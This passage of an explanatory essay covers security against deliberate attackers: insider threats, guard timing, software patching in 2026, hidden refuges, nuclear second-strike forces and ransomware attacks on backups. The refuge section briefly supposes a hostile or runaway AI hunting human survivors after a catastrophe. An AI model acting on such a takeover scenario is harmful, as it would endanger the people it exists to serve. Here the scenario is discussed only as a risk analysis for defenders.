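| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | More than 99% |

Bunn considers a percentage loss more plausible, because experienced managers protect many facilities with large guard forces and evidently don't believe six guards are useless. Mock attacks could provide some real data, but guards who know an attack is coming are unlikely to shirk.

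Bunn also replies that a larger guard force is less vulnerable to an insider. Against three attackers, a force of five with one traitor is in serious trouble, while a force of 20 with one traitor can probably cope. A larger force also has enough people to put two on every critical task. The comparison works for a gunfight, but a traitor who quietly opens a door can do as much harm in the larger force. Bunn himself later noted that no response force acted before the thief had finished in any known theft of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

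Hiring quickly may make matters worse, because managers may do weaker background checks. If a site doubles its force from 50 to 100 and the probability that any one member is an insider rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the probability of at least one insider rises from about 5% to 18%.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Managers in the model hire guards whenever security seems too low, but they can properly supervise only a limited number. Beyond that limit, terrorists find it easier to infiltrate the force, which lowers security and leads the managers to hire more guards. Security improved at first, then declined before reaching the managers' target. Shirking alone wasted guards without making security worse than before, but it aggravated the infiltration problem. Overcompensation alone did not cause a backfire either, but it left the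 system more exposed to infiltration. The simulation supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses.

This support is limited because the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about infiltration. The 2007 conference version assumes that a force 20% larger than managers can supervise is 20 times as easy to infiltrate as one they can just manage. Ghaffarzadegan also ran a version in which supervision grew along with the force, and the extra guards then did raise security to the target. This suggests that a site should expand its supervision before or along with its guard force, which is sensible even if the true effect is much smaller.

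### Anthrax letters and a drained turbine

In autumn 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax, and five died. The US Justice Department investigated for more than eight years and concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the army's main biodefence laboratory who had helped to develop an anthrax vaccine.

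Nobody seriously disputes that the attack happened, but the case against Ivins is less certain. He died in 2008 before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011, a National Academies committee reviewed the investigation's science and found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The case therefore also depends on circumstantial evidence about his access, behaviour and motives. Bunn and Sagan think the best available evidence points to Ivins.

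If they are right, the letters show how much an insider can bypass. Ivins handled anthrax as part of his job, so he had the kind of practical skill that Aum Shinrikyo lacked. Screening for terrorist sympathies would not have helped, because he had none. His suspected motive was to revive interest in anthrax defence, and with it the value of his own work. Bunn and Sagan add that the death toll would probably have been much higher if he had wanted to kill many people.

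In 2014, someone who was clearly an insider opened a locked valve at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, and drained the lubricant from the turbine, which overheated. The plant shut for months, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. By late 2016, investigators had not identified the saboteur. Bunn thought it might have been a disgruntled employee, possibly in a labour dispute, since this kind of damage could not have released radiation and nobody tried to publicise it.

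Investigators also found that Ilyass Boughalab, a contractor's employee with clearance for the plant's most sensitive areas, had left to fight for Islamic State almost two years before the sabotage. He had nothing to do with the damage to the turbine. Relatives said he had become radicalised after receiving the clearance. If so, the original check could not have caught it.

### Badges and warning signs

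Background checks are supposed to keep dangerous people from becoming insiders. The US homeland security inspector general told Congress that the TSA and airport operators must complete these checks before a worker gets a badge that allows unescorted access to secure areas (Roth, 2016). In November 2026, the inspector general's office reported that they had not always done so.

Bureaucracy Times' *TSA Let Uncleared Airport Workers Access Secure Areas, Watchdog Finds* (2026) describes an airport that gave a worker a badge in November 2023, before the TSA had finished its assessment. In December the TSA, which had been unable to verify the worker's right to work in the United States, told the airport not to issue the badge, but the airport did not revoke it until late May 2024. The inspector general did not find that the worker was a terrorist or had committed a crime.

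The auditors also found that some airports broke the rules for up to 1,082 days. The TSA did not consistently carry out follow-up inspections to check whether airports had corrected violations, and it fined nobody for the early badges. Newhouse says about 20 airports were involved. The failures show a gap in the vetting layer, but it is unclear from them whether any attacker used it.

A check is equally useless if officials don't act on its results. The same watchdog made a similar finding about immigration staff, which Newhouse (2026) reports in *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*. The department disputes the finding, saying it is wrong to suggest that these employees spent years in national security posts without appropriate vetting.

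Organisations also miss warnings from their own staff. Bunn and Sagan's guide describes several recurring errors:

- Managers assume that disloyal people work somewhere else.
- They rely too much on background checks, or on one impressive device.
- They plan for a single insider and ignore conspiracies.
- They assume that staff follow the security rules.
- Colleagues notice alarming behaviour and don't report it, or pass a difficult employee on to another department.

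Before Major Nidal Hasan shot and killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues and superiors for years, yet every formal review of his performance was positive. Two FBI-led teams knew about his emails to a suspected terrorist, and each thought the other was watching for more. Ivins had emailed a staff member about his own worsening paranoia and imagined a headline about a paranoid man working with anthrax, but the recipient did not report it.

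Bunn and Sagan cite a study of computer sabotage in which 97% of the insiders had previously worried supervisors or colleagues. Such warning signs are less useful than that figure makes them look, because many harmless people also worry their colleagues. If one employee in 1,000 is a would-be saboteur and 10% of harmless employees behave worryingly at some point, only about 1% of those who cause concern are would-be saboteurs. That may be why people hesitate to report a friend, especially if a report could end the friend's career. Bunn suggests making it routine for employees under strain to leave sensitive work for a while, get help and come back. A mistaken report would then do much less harm, so colleagues would have less reason to keep quiet.

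Insiders can also corrupt the tests meant to expose weaknesses. In 2004, the US Department of Energy's inspector general found that guards at the Y-12 nuclear weapons complex in Tennessee had cheated in mock attacks for years. Their managers had told them in advance which buildings the attackers would target, and several participants said that guards had disabled the sensors that registered hits. The guards' employer had received "outstanding" scores and $2.2 million in bonuses.

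### Two people instead of one

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles critical material or enters a critical area. Each must be able to see what the other is doing and know enough to recognise a wrong action. The United States uses the rule for handling nuclear weapons, and Russia's nuclear weapons guards follow a three-person rule.

If one person in 1,000 is disloyal and loyalties are independent, both members will be disloyal in one pair in a million. But colleagues share friends, grievances and beliefs. If a disloyal person's partner has a 10% chance of also being disloyal, the figure rises to one pair in 10,000. The two guards who killed Indira Gandhi belonged to the same community and had the same reason for anger, so having a second guard gave no protection.

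An insider who has no accomplice must recruit one, and this is a form of probing. Each colleague the insider approaches agrees with probability s, and one who refuses reports the approach with probability c. The formula for repeated attempts, s / (s + (1 − s)c), then gives the chance of finding an accomplice before somebody reports the plot:

| Colleague agrees | Colleague who refuses reports it | Insider finds an accomplice |
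|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 30% | 5% | 90% |

The two-person rule therefore depends on the same willingness to report that was missing at Fort Hood. The last row represents an insider who approaches only close friends who share the grievance.

Conspiracies are common enough to plan for. Conspiracies made up about 10% of cases in one database of insider crimes that Bunn and Sagan cite. Bunn reports that in a later study of major non-nuclear thefts, cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one. The kind of crime may explain the difference, since stealing millions from a well-guarded vault usually takes more help than ordinary theft. Yet most experts in a survey covering countries with weapons-usable nuclear material did not consider a group of insiders a credible threat in their own country.

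Rotation, which means regularly changing people's posts or partners, makes it harder for two conspirators to be on duty together. If a manager pairs 20 workers at random for every shift, two particular workers will share one shift in 19 on average. That delays them by about a month, which may not matter to insiders who can plan for years. Rotation works better against a slow theft like Smirnov's, because a new partner or successor may notice missing material or altered records. But it also gives more people access to each post, which raises N.

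Continuous vetting repeats checks after hiring, for example by monitoring criminal records and following up reports from colleagues. It can catch some people who change after their first check. Re-investigating staff every few years may be too slow, because Boughalab and others apparently became radicalised within months. The airport auditors also found that airports had not enrolled all their workers in ongoing criminal-record monitoring. Even a complete system may miss somebody like Hanssen, who knew how the FBI looked for spies and avoided jobs that would have required a lie-detector test.

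Vetting will not detect a loyal employee who is forced to help an attacker. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Belfast, where opening the vault required two managers. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped the managers' families and forced both managers to cooperate. Prosecutors later charged one of the two with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. A gang that can threaten one family can often threaten two, so a second keyholder adds less protection against coercion than against greed.

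Some measures work whatever an insider's motives are. A site can store dangerous material in fewer places and let fewer people reach it, which lowers N directly. It can also keep nuclear material in fuel assemblies too heavy for a person to carry, and put backup safety equipment far from the primary equipment, so that a saboteur has to reach both.

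## Acting faster than detection and response

A saboteur who has to reach both the primary and the backup equipment needs more time, but the delay helps the defenders only if they already know about the attack. Fences, doors and vaults rarely keep out a well-equipped intruder for good, so their main use is to delay the intruder until guards arrive.

### The race between intruder and guards

Security engineers divide physical protection into detection, delay and response. The IAEA's *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* gives detailed guidance on combining them at nuclear sites. The delay remaining after detection must exceed the time the guards need to respond, including the time to check the alarm and get into position.

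Suppose an intruder wants to wreck a pump inside a vault. The intruder needs 200 seconds to get from the outer fence to the building, and another 300 seconds to break through the door, open the vault and destroy the pump. The only alarm goes off when the intruder starts breaking through the building door. The guards take 420 seconds to respond to the alarm, so they arrive 120 seconds after the pump is destroyed.

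| Change to the site | Length of the whole attack | Time left after the alarm | Guards arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 s | 300 s | 120 s too late |
| Extra 180 s barrier outside the building | 680 s | 300 s | 120 s too late |
| Extra 180 s barrier inside the building | 680 s | 480 s | 60 s early |
| Alarm on the outer fence | 500 s | 500 s | 80 s early |
| Guards stationed 240 s away | 500 s | 300 s | 60 s early |

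The extra barrier outside the building lengthens the attack and might deter an intruder without the right tools, but the guards still get the alarm only 300 seconds before the attack would be complete. Moving the alarm to the fence gives them more time to respond without any new barrier, although outdoor sensors also tend to react to animals and bad weather.

Sensors and guards can both fail, so engineers estimate a site's effectiveness as

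P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

The probability of interruption is the chance that the defenders detect an intruder early enough for guards to arrive before the intruder completes the task. The critical detection point is the last sensor that leaves the guards enough time to do this, and detection after it does not count towards interruption. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that guards who arrive in time gain control of the intruder.

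Suppose the site now has independent sensors on the fence, the building door and the vault, which detect an intruder with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. The probability that at least one detects the intruder is 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 99.95%. But the guards are 420 seconds away, and only the fence sensor gives them enough warning, so the probability of interruption is 0.5. If the guards win 80% of the fights they reach in time, the site's effectiveness is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, meaning it stops two in five intruders.

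If the guards are stationed 240 seconds away, they can also arrive in time when the door sensor raises the alarm. This raises the probability of interruption to 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, and effectiveness to 0.76.

These calculations use fixed times, but guards get lost and intruders' drills break. Tsvetkov's method for nuclear sites simulates both the guards' and the intruders' times and calculates the probability that the guards take longer. This variation can matter a great deal when the margin is small. If the fence alarm leaves the guards 500 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 80, and they take 420 on average, with a standard deviation of 60, they will be late about 21% of the time, assuming independent normal distributions. An opponent can raise that probability by attacking on a night when snow blocks the road.

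### How an opponent chooses the tempo

Intruders can use the timing rule too. It makes sense for them to move quietly until the critical detection point, because they lose nothing by going slowly while undetected. After that point the guards can't arrive in time, so intruders do better to hurry, however much noise that causes.

At the improved site, the guards are 240 seconds away. An intruder spends twenty minutes crawling under the fence, which cuts the chance of detection there from 0.5 to 0.1. At the building, the intruder uses explosives and finishes in 100 seconds, rather than the 300 needed with a drill. The door alarm then comes too late, which leaves only the fence sensor. Effectiveness falls from 0.76 to 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, although every barrier and sensor is still in place. If the guards were still 420 seconds away, an intruder with explosives could ignore the fence alarm as well.

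Not every opponent can do this. Explosives are hard to get and can kill the person using them. An intruder who doesn't know where the sensors are can't tell when to switch from stealth to speed, though an insider often can.

An opponent can also stay hidden until the damage is done. Leonid Smirnov stole uranium in small amounts, and each theft ended before anyone noticed, so guards had no chance to stop him. Thicker doors do little against such a thief, but frequent stock checks can at least end the series of thefts sooner. An epidemic can also spread unnoticed without any skill on the attacker's part, because cases multiply before doctors diagnose the first one.

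The opponent can also open with a diversion. Suppose an accomplice starts a fire at the far gate, 700 seconds from the vault. If all the guards go to the fire, even the fence alarm will come too late. If half stay behind, they can still reach the vault in time, but the smaller team may win only 50% of its fights instead of 80%. A diversion can therefore lower either the probability that the guards arrive in time or the probability that they win. Holding a reserve back from the first alarm protects against this, but it weakens the response when the first alarm is the real attack.

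### Software flaws and patches in 2026

Software security involves a similar race. When somebody finds a flaw, developers write a fix, called a patch, and every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Attackers try to exploit the flaw before that happens. Unlike in the case of the guarded vault, the patch can help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

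Detection of software flaws has become much faster. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws received public identifiers between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. According to the security company VulnCheck, researchers found most of them with the help of AI. Some of the longer-term growth is due to more organisations being able to issue the identifiers, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks flaws and their exploitation.

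Repairs have not kept up. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and software companies access to its strongest models to look for flaws. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's analysis of Anthropic's public figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
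| Found, including unconfirmed candidates | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Listed, without duplicates and withdrawn entries | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers, not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The gap is probably smaller than the last two rows suggest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the analysis against Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws with a published fix, including the 217. By that count, about 12% of reported flaws have a fix, not 4%. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data about flaws.

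Even 12% is low after seven months, and the main obstacle seems to be the human labour required. By October, Anthropic had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but people had reviewed only about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them, leaving the maintainers to do the checking. Poireault reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 did not describe a vulnerability. A large number of reports can take up responders' time much as a diversion does, even if nobody intends it to.

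### How long defenders have

Estimates of the time from disclosure to exploitation vary widely. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, cites a Google estimate in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery* that the mean has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that exploitation starts on average a week before disclosure. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* puts the median at 80 days for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5.

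All three have fallen, but they measure different things. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull a mean below zero, while VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that attackers started using years after publication. The spread is more informative than any of the averages. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23% on or before the day of publication and another 15% within the following month.

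Meanwhile, patching has slowed. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, a summary of Verizon's annual report on data breaches, gives the median time to patch as 43 days, up from 32. Attackers had therefore used about 38% of the flaws on VulnCheck's list before a typical organisation would have patched them, though the comparison is rough because the two companies studied different sets of flaws. Faster patching could help with the 15%, but attackers used the other 23% before defenders could respond, so stopping those attacks requires defences that don't depend on knowing the flaw.

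Attackers can exploit a software flaw within days of its disclosure. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI agent had found in a defensive search. Google's researchers saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven days. The researchers think attackers may find it easier to use AI to turn published flaws and patches into attacks than to look for unknown flaws.

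In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and attacks on the flaw it fixes. It ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws first. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), agencies have three days in the worst cases and must also check whether an attacker has already got in. The check is sensible because a patch does not remove an attacker who got in before it was installed.

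### Evidence that defenders are coping

Attackers ignore most flaws. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, equal to about 1.4% of the 100,222 published. The share was the same in the first half of the year and had been as high as 2.7% in late 2023. According to Hinton (2026) in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, Cisco's security research unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose by 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose by 37%.

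Flaws found with AI do not seem especially dangerous either. VulnCheck identified 1,061 of them and found that attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The number of flaws exploited within a month of publication was also about the same as in earlier years.

The 1.4% is only partly reassuring, because the number of published flaws is growing fast and even a steady share means more exploited flaws for defenders to deal with. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, its figures of 495 by the end of June and 1,363 by mid-November mean that the monthly number of exploited flaws more than doubled. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because changes in who can issue identifiers affect only the published total. Evidence of exploitation can also take months to appear, so the share for flaws published in 2026 may still rise.

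A better reason for optimism is that defenders use the same tools as attackers. VulnCheck, which is sceptical of Anthropic's larger claims, thinks that for now, giving defenders more advanced models will probably help them more than it helps attackers. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. Both arguments depend on patching, because finding a flaw protects no one until users install the patch. An attacker who finds the same flaw can use it straight away.

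### When to automate the response

Automation can shorten response time as effectively as stationing guards closer. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, recommends ways to deal with what it calls machine-speed threats. If an attack takes seconds, as one by an AI system might, a defence that waits for a person to approve each step will respond too late.

Installing a tested patch automatically is a good candidate, since it removes most of the 43 days. Writing the patch automatically is riskier. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two AI models from the first half of 2026 to fix six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom blocked every known line of attack without wrongly changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place, which is worse than an obvious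 failure because defenders would stop looking. Newer models may do better, but someone would have to run the same test on them to confirm it.

An opponent may also be able to trigger an automatic response deliberately. Many organisations lock an account after several wrong passwords, which is a good defence against guessing. Suppose two of a company's 2,000 employees lock themselves out by mistake on an ordinary day. An opponent with a list of usernames could lock out all 2,000 in a minute, including the security team, and then begin the real attack. The company's records of accidental lockouts would not reveal this risk.

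Automation is therefore safest when a mistaken response does little harm or when an outsider can't easily cause one. Disconnecting one laptop for ten minutes does little harm, unlike shutting down a hospital's whole network. The company with the lockouts could instead make each wrong password add a short wait for the device that sent it. That would still slow guessing from any one device while letting employees log in from their own.

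## Attacks on refuges, backups and recovery

If an attack gets past every other defence, people have to recover from it, which may mean restoring files from a backup, repairing a power station or, in the worst case, rebuilding a society from a few survivors. Planners usually prepare for recovery with accidents in mind. For example, a hospital keeps a generator for power cuts, which don't themselves disable the generator.

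An attacker can try to prevent recovery by wrecking the backup generator before cutting the power, or by waiting for the repair and attacking again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would alone. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions are extremely unlikely to happen so close together by chance, but an adversary can choose when to cause the second catastrophe.

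### Refuges and the people who might look for them

A refuge is a shelter or isolated settlement meant to keep some people alive through a global catastrophe. Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, derives the idea from the safety barriers that engineers use against failures they can't predict. The proposed refuges would be underground and house about 150 people each, with a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms and supplies for decades. A lottery like the one for jury duty would pick most of the residents, and a new group would take over every year or so. People would always be living there, so nobody would have to reach the refuge after a warning.

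Jebari recommends putting the refuge far from cities, letting residents seal it from inside and making its location a state secret, because desperate or hostile survivors might try to get in. But these intruders are other victims of the catastrophe, and whoever caused it may have had years to look for the refuge beforehand. The lottery also makes the secret hard to keep. Over thirty years, 4,500 people would have lived there, not counting builders and suppliers. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the location away, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9999^4500, or about 36%.

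The reactor could also reveal the refuge's location. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, explain that an underground refuge will overheat unless it gets rid of its waste heat. They suggest sending the heat to the surface, into rock or groundwater, or into a glacier, but heat at the surface might be visible to a satellite.

In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) is more sceptical. A refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilisation recover in ways that other survivors can't. Most catastrophes would be too weak or too destructive for that. Submarine crews and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples also already serve as refuges. Beckstead puts runaway AI and alien invasion in the "overkill" group, because enemies that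 powerful could probably destroy any survivors easily. The rest of the analysis is therefore mostly about catastrophes in which nobody is hunting for survivors. The main exception is a scenario in which a madman uses crop-dusting aircraft to infect isolated peoples.

A refuge might survive even a very powerful adversary if the adversary decides that searching for it isn't worth the effort. Turchin and Green suggest in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* that a hostile AI might not spend the resources to hunt down small groups in remote places while they pose no immediate risk to it, though they add that its calculation could change. An army of malfunctioning drones might also run out of fuel or ammunition before it reached a distant island.

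During the Second World War, Germany used remote islands in the Arctic and the Southern Ocean as secret bases. The Allies later sent cruisers to Kerguelen, in the southern Indian Ocean, despite its remoteness, to check whether any Germans were hiding there.

Turchin and Green also say that a good island refuge should be thousands of kilometres from large settlements and have fertile land, a protected harbour and a mountain about a kilometre high for shelter from tsunamis. They think only a few of Earth's roughly one million islands may be suitable. Having so few candidates makes the planners' job easier, but an attacker can apply the same criteria and search only those islands.

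Engineers already design military submarines to hide from an enemy. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) treats hiding as a minor advantage because it matters less in natural catastrophes, but notes that bunkers at known sites are much easier to target. It proposes converting old American missile submarines. Replacing a submarine's 24 missiles with 1,416 tonnes of supplies would sustain its crew of 155 for five years, at 5 kilograms per person per day.

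Five years is also about as long as Turchin and Green think a submarine can last without an overhaul in port. An attacker who can't find it at sea could therefore destroy the ports and wait. In one of their more ambitious plans, each of about ten submarines has its own island with docks and stores, which would make rebuilding easier but give the attacker a fixed target. They would have a converted submarine send out a signal so that navies didn't mistake it for a warship. The signal could be switched off when the submarine needed to hide.

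### What a leaked list does

Suppose a government builds ten hidden refuges, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The attacker destroys all ten with probability 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a list of the locations leaks to an attacker who is able to destroy them all. The total risk becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.100005

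or about 10%. Nearly all the risk now comes from the list. Building another ten refuges would not help, and neither would hiding each one better.

More refuges may even make things worse, because each new one adds builders, suppliers and residents who might reveal the full list of refuges. In the next table, each refuge adds an independent 1% chance of such a leak.

| Refuges | Attacker finds them all without the list | List leaks | All lost |
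|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% | 31% |
| 2 | 9% | 2% | 11% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 20 | Practically 0% | 18% | 18% |

Four refuges are the best number here. Against a hazard that isn't looking for them, twenty would always be better than four.

The government could instead keep no list, so that the people at each refuge know only their own location. Suppose each of the ten locations leaks independently with probability 0.1. The attacker then destroys a given refuge with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and all ten with probability 0.37¹⁰, or about 5 in 100,000. Keeping no list therefore cuts the risk of losing all ten by a factor of about 2,000, even though at least one location is more likely than not to leak.

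Refuges can't easily help one another if they don't know where the others are. Beckstead thinks that one of the most promising uses for refuges is coordination after a social collapse, when the people inside might be the only organised group with food, equipment and the right skills in one place. Ten groups that can't find one another would lose some of this advantage. Radio could restore part of it, because a refuge can listen to a broadcast without revealing where it is, although replying could reveal its location.

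There is little evidence on how often such secrets leak. During the Cold War, the United States built a secret bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia. A journalist exposed it in the early 1990s, and it is no longer in operation. Beckstead notes that other bunkers may still be unknown to the public. The known cases are a poor guide because they exclude any bunker that has stayed secret.

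### Nuclear forces built to survive an attack

States have built several large resilience systems with an intelligent enemy in mind. Beckstead describes Switzerland's bunkers, which reportedly have room for the whole population, and the network of bunkers that the United States built to keep its government running after a nuclear strike. Another such system is a second-strike force, which consists of nuclear weapons that can survive an enemy's first attack and retaliate. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), a summary by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press of their own research, military planners have protected these weapons in three ways:

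- hardening, such as putting missiles in reinforced underground silos
- concealment, which means hiding weapons and moving them around
- redundancy, which means having many weapons of several kinds, so that some survive

Lieber and Press argue that technology is eroding the first two, while cuts in the number of weapons since the Cold War have weakened the third. The argument about hardening is the clearest. In 1985, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo. By 2017, better guidance had raised this to about 90%. The effect on a field of 200 silos is large if each warhead succeeds or fails independently:

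| | Silos left after one warhead each | Silos left after two warheads each |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 182 | 166 |
| 2017 | 20 | 2 |

In 1985, sending a second warhead was also less useful than the table suggests, because the first explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead to arrive. According to Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed this problem because a modern warhead may fail in flight but will not miss and explode nearby, so an attacker can send several to the same silo.

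Concealment is harder to assess. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press say that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. They also point out that during parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A tracking method that works on one submarine may work on the whole fleet, so it can have much the same effect as a leaked list.

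Several critics accepted the point about silos but not the one about submarines. In a 2018 exchange in *Physics and Society*, the physicist Alvin Saperstein wrote that Lieber and Press had shown no significant threat to missiles on submarines deep in the ocean, which could still retaliate. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, similarly objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to doubt that America's missile submarines would survive.

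Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald made a broader objection in the same exchange as Saperstein. Lieber and Press had listed improvements for the side that searches, but the side that hides can improve too, for example by jamming sensors or attacking satellites. Lieber and Press agreed that countermeasures can work, but replied that rich countries will find it easier than poor ones to keep their forces safe, and that many states keep their mobile missiles and aircraft in hardened shelters, which an attacker would strike first.

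The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than "a new era" for everyone. Ludvik notes that secrecy forced Lieber and Press to rely on Cold War data about submarines, so they could show only how vulnerable submarines were then. Their detailed study of mobile missiles covered North Korea's roads, and they acknowledged in a footnote that the results can't be applied directly to countries as large as Russia or China. A small state with few roads, facing an opponent with far better technology, has good reason to worry, but the public evidence that American submarines are vulnerable is weak.

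AI could change this by making launchers and submarines easier to find. In Rodriguez's summary of an interview recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argue that AI will give no country total dominance as long as its rivals keep secure second-strike forces. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* agrees that a successful disarming strike is nearly impossible today, because the attacker doesn't know where all the launchers and submarines are, but argues that AI-assisted research could change that by the mid-2030s. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) warns that AI, combined with sensors almost everywhere and precise conventional weapons, could endanger mobile forces, but adds that rivals may be able to use the same technologies to restore the balance.

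### When protecting the backup creates new dangers

States that fear an attack on their weapons can build more of them, and FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warns that this leads to arms races. They can also plan to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive, or give commanders in the field authority to launch in case the capital can't reach them. Each measure makes the force harder to disarm, but the last two also make it easier to start a war by mistake.

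One such mistake nearly happened in 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* retells political scientist Scott Sagan's account of a bear that set off an intruder alarm at a military base near Duluth, Minnesota. The alert spread to other bases, and at Volk airfield in Wisconsin the wrong alarm went off, signalling that war had begun. An officer recognised the error before fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off. Von Hippel (2017), replying to Lieber and Press in *Comments on “The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability”*, quotes former US defence secretary William Perry as saying that the real danger had always been blundering into nuclear war, never a surprise attack.

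Nuclear forces have the same coordination problem as refuges. A submarine that survives an attack can't carry out an order to retaliate if the order never reaches it. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that new technology has made command and communication systems in particular less survivable. An attacker may therefore do better to target a few command posts than to hunt for every submarine.

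In other respects, a refuge is harder to protect than a nuclear force. A nuclear force has to survive only until it can retaliate, and a few submarines may be enough for that. A refuge has to last for years, and its residents must eventually come out and farm in the open, where they are easier to find. States also spend far more on missile submarines than anyone has spent on refuges for humanity.

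### Attacks on backups and repairs

Criminals routinely attack recovery systems. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts an organisation's files so that attackers can demand money for the key. An organisation with a good backup doesn't need the key, so the attackers look for the backup first. CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* warns that most attackers try to delete or encrypt any backups they can reach, and advises keeping copies offline.

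*The Impact of Compromised Backups on Ransomware Outcomes* (Sophos, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 3,000 organisations hit by ransomware. In 94% of cases the attackers tried to compromise the backups, and 57% of these attempts succeeded. Organisations whose backups were compromised were almost twice as likely to pay the ransom. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and the survey left out organisations that had stopped the attackers earlier. Even so, a company badly underestimates the risk if it assumes its backup will fail only as often as its disks do.

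Having many copies helps little if one attack can reach them all. In June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping company Maersk. The American and British governments later blamed the Russian military. Greenberg (2018) reports in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* that Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, the servers that record who may use which parts of a network. They continually copied data from one another so that any one could restore the rest, but nobody had planned for losing them all at once.

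NotPetya wiped all but one of the 150 servers that held the data Maersk needed to rebuild its network. The remaining server, in Ghana, survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Staff carried its data to England for the rebuild. Maersk's chairman later said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. If the 150 servers had failed independently, even with probability 0.9 each, Maersk would have lost them all in only about one in 7 million such attacks. But the failures were not independent. The software was also spreading indiscriminately, and an attacker targeting Maersk could have waited for the Ghana server to come back online.

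Deliberately keeping a copy offline gives the same protection as that accident, but more reliably. A company that makes a copy every Sunday can still lose up to a week's work. And if a patient intruder was already in the system when the company made the copy, restoring the files may also restore the intruder's access.

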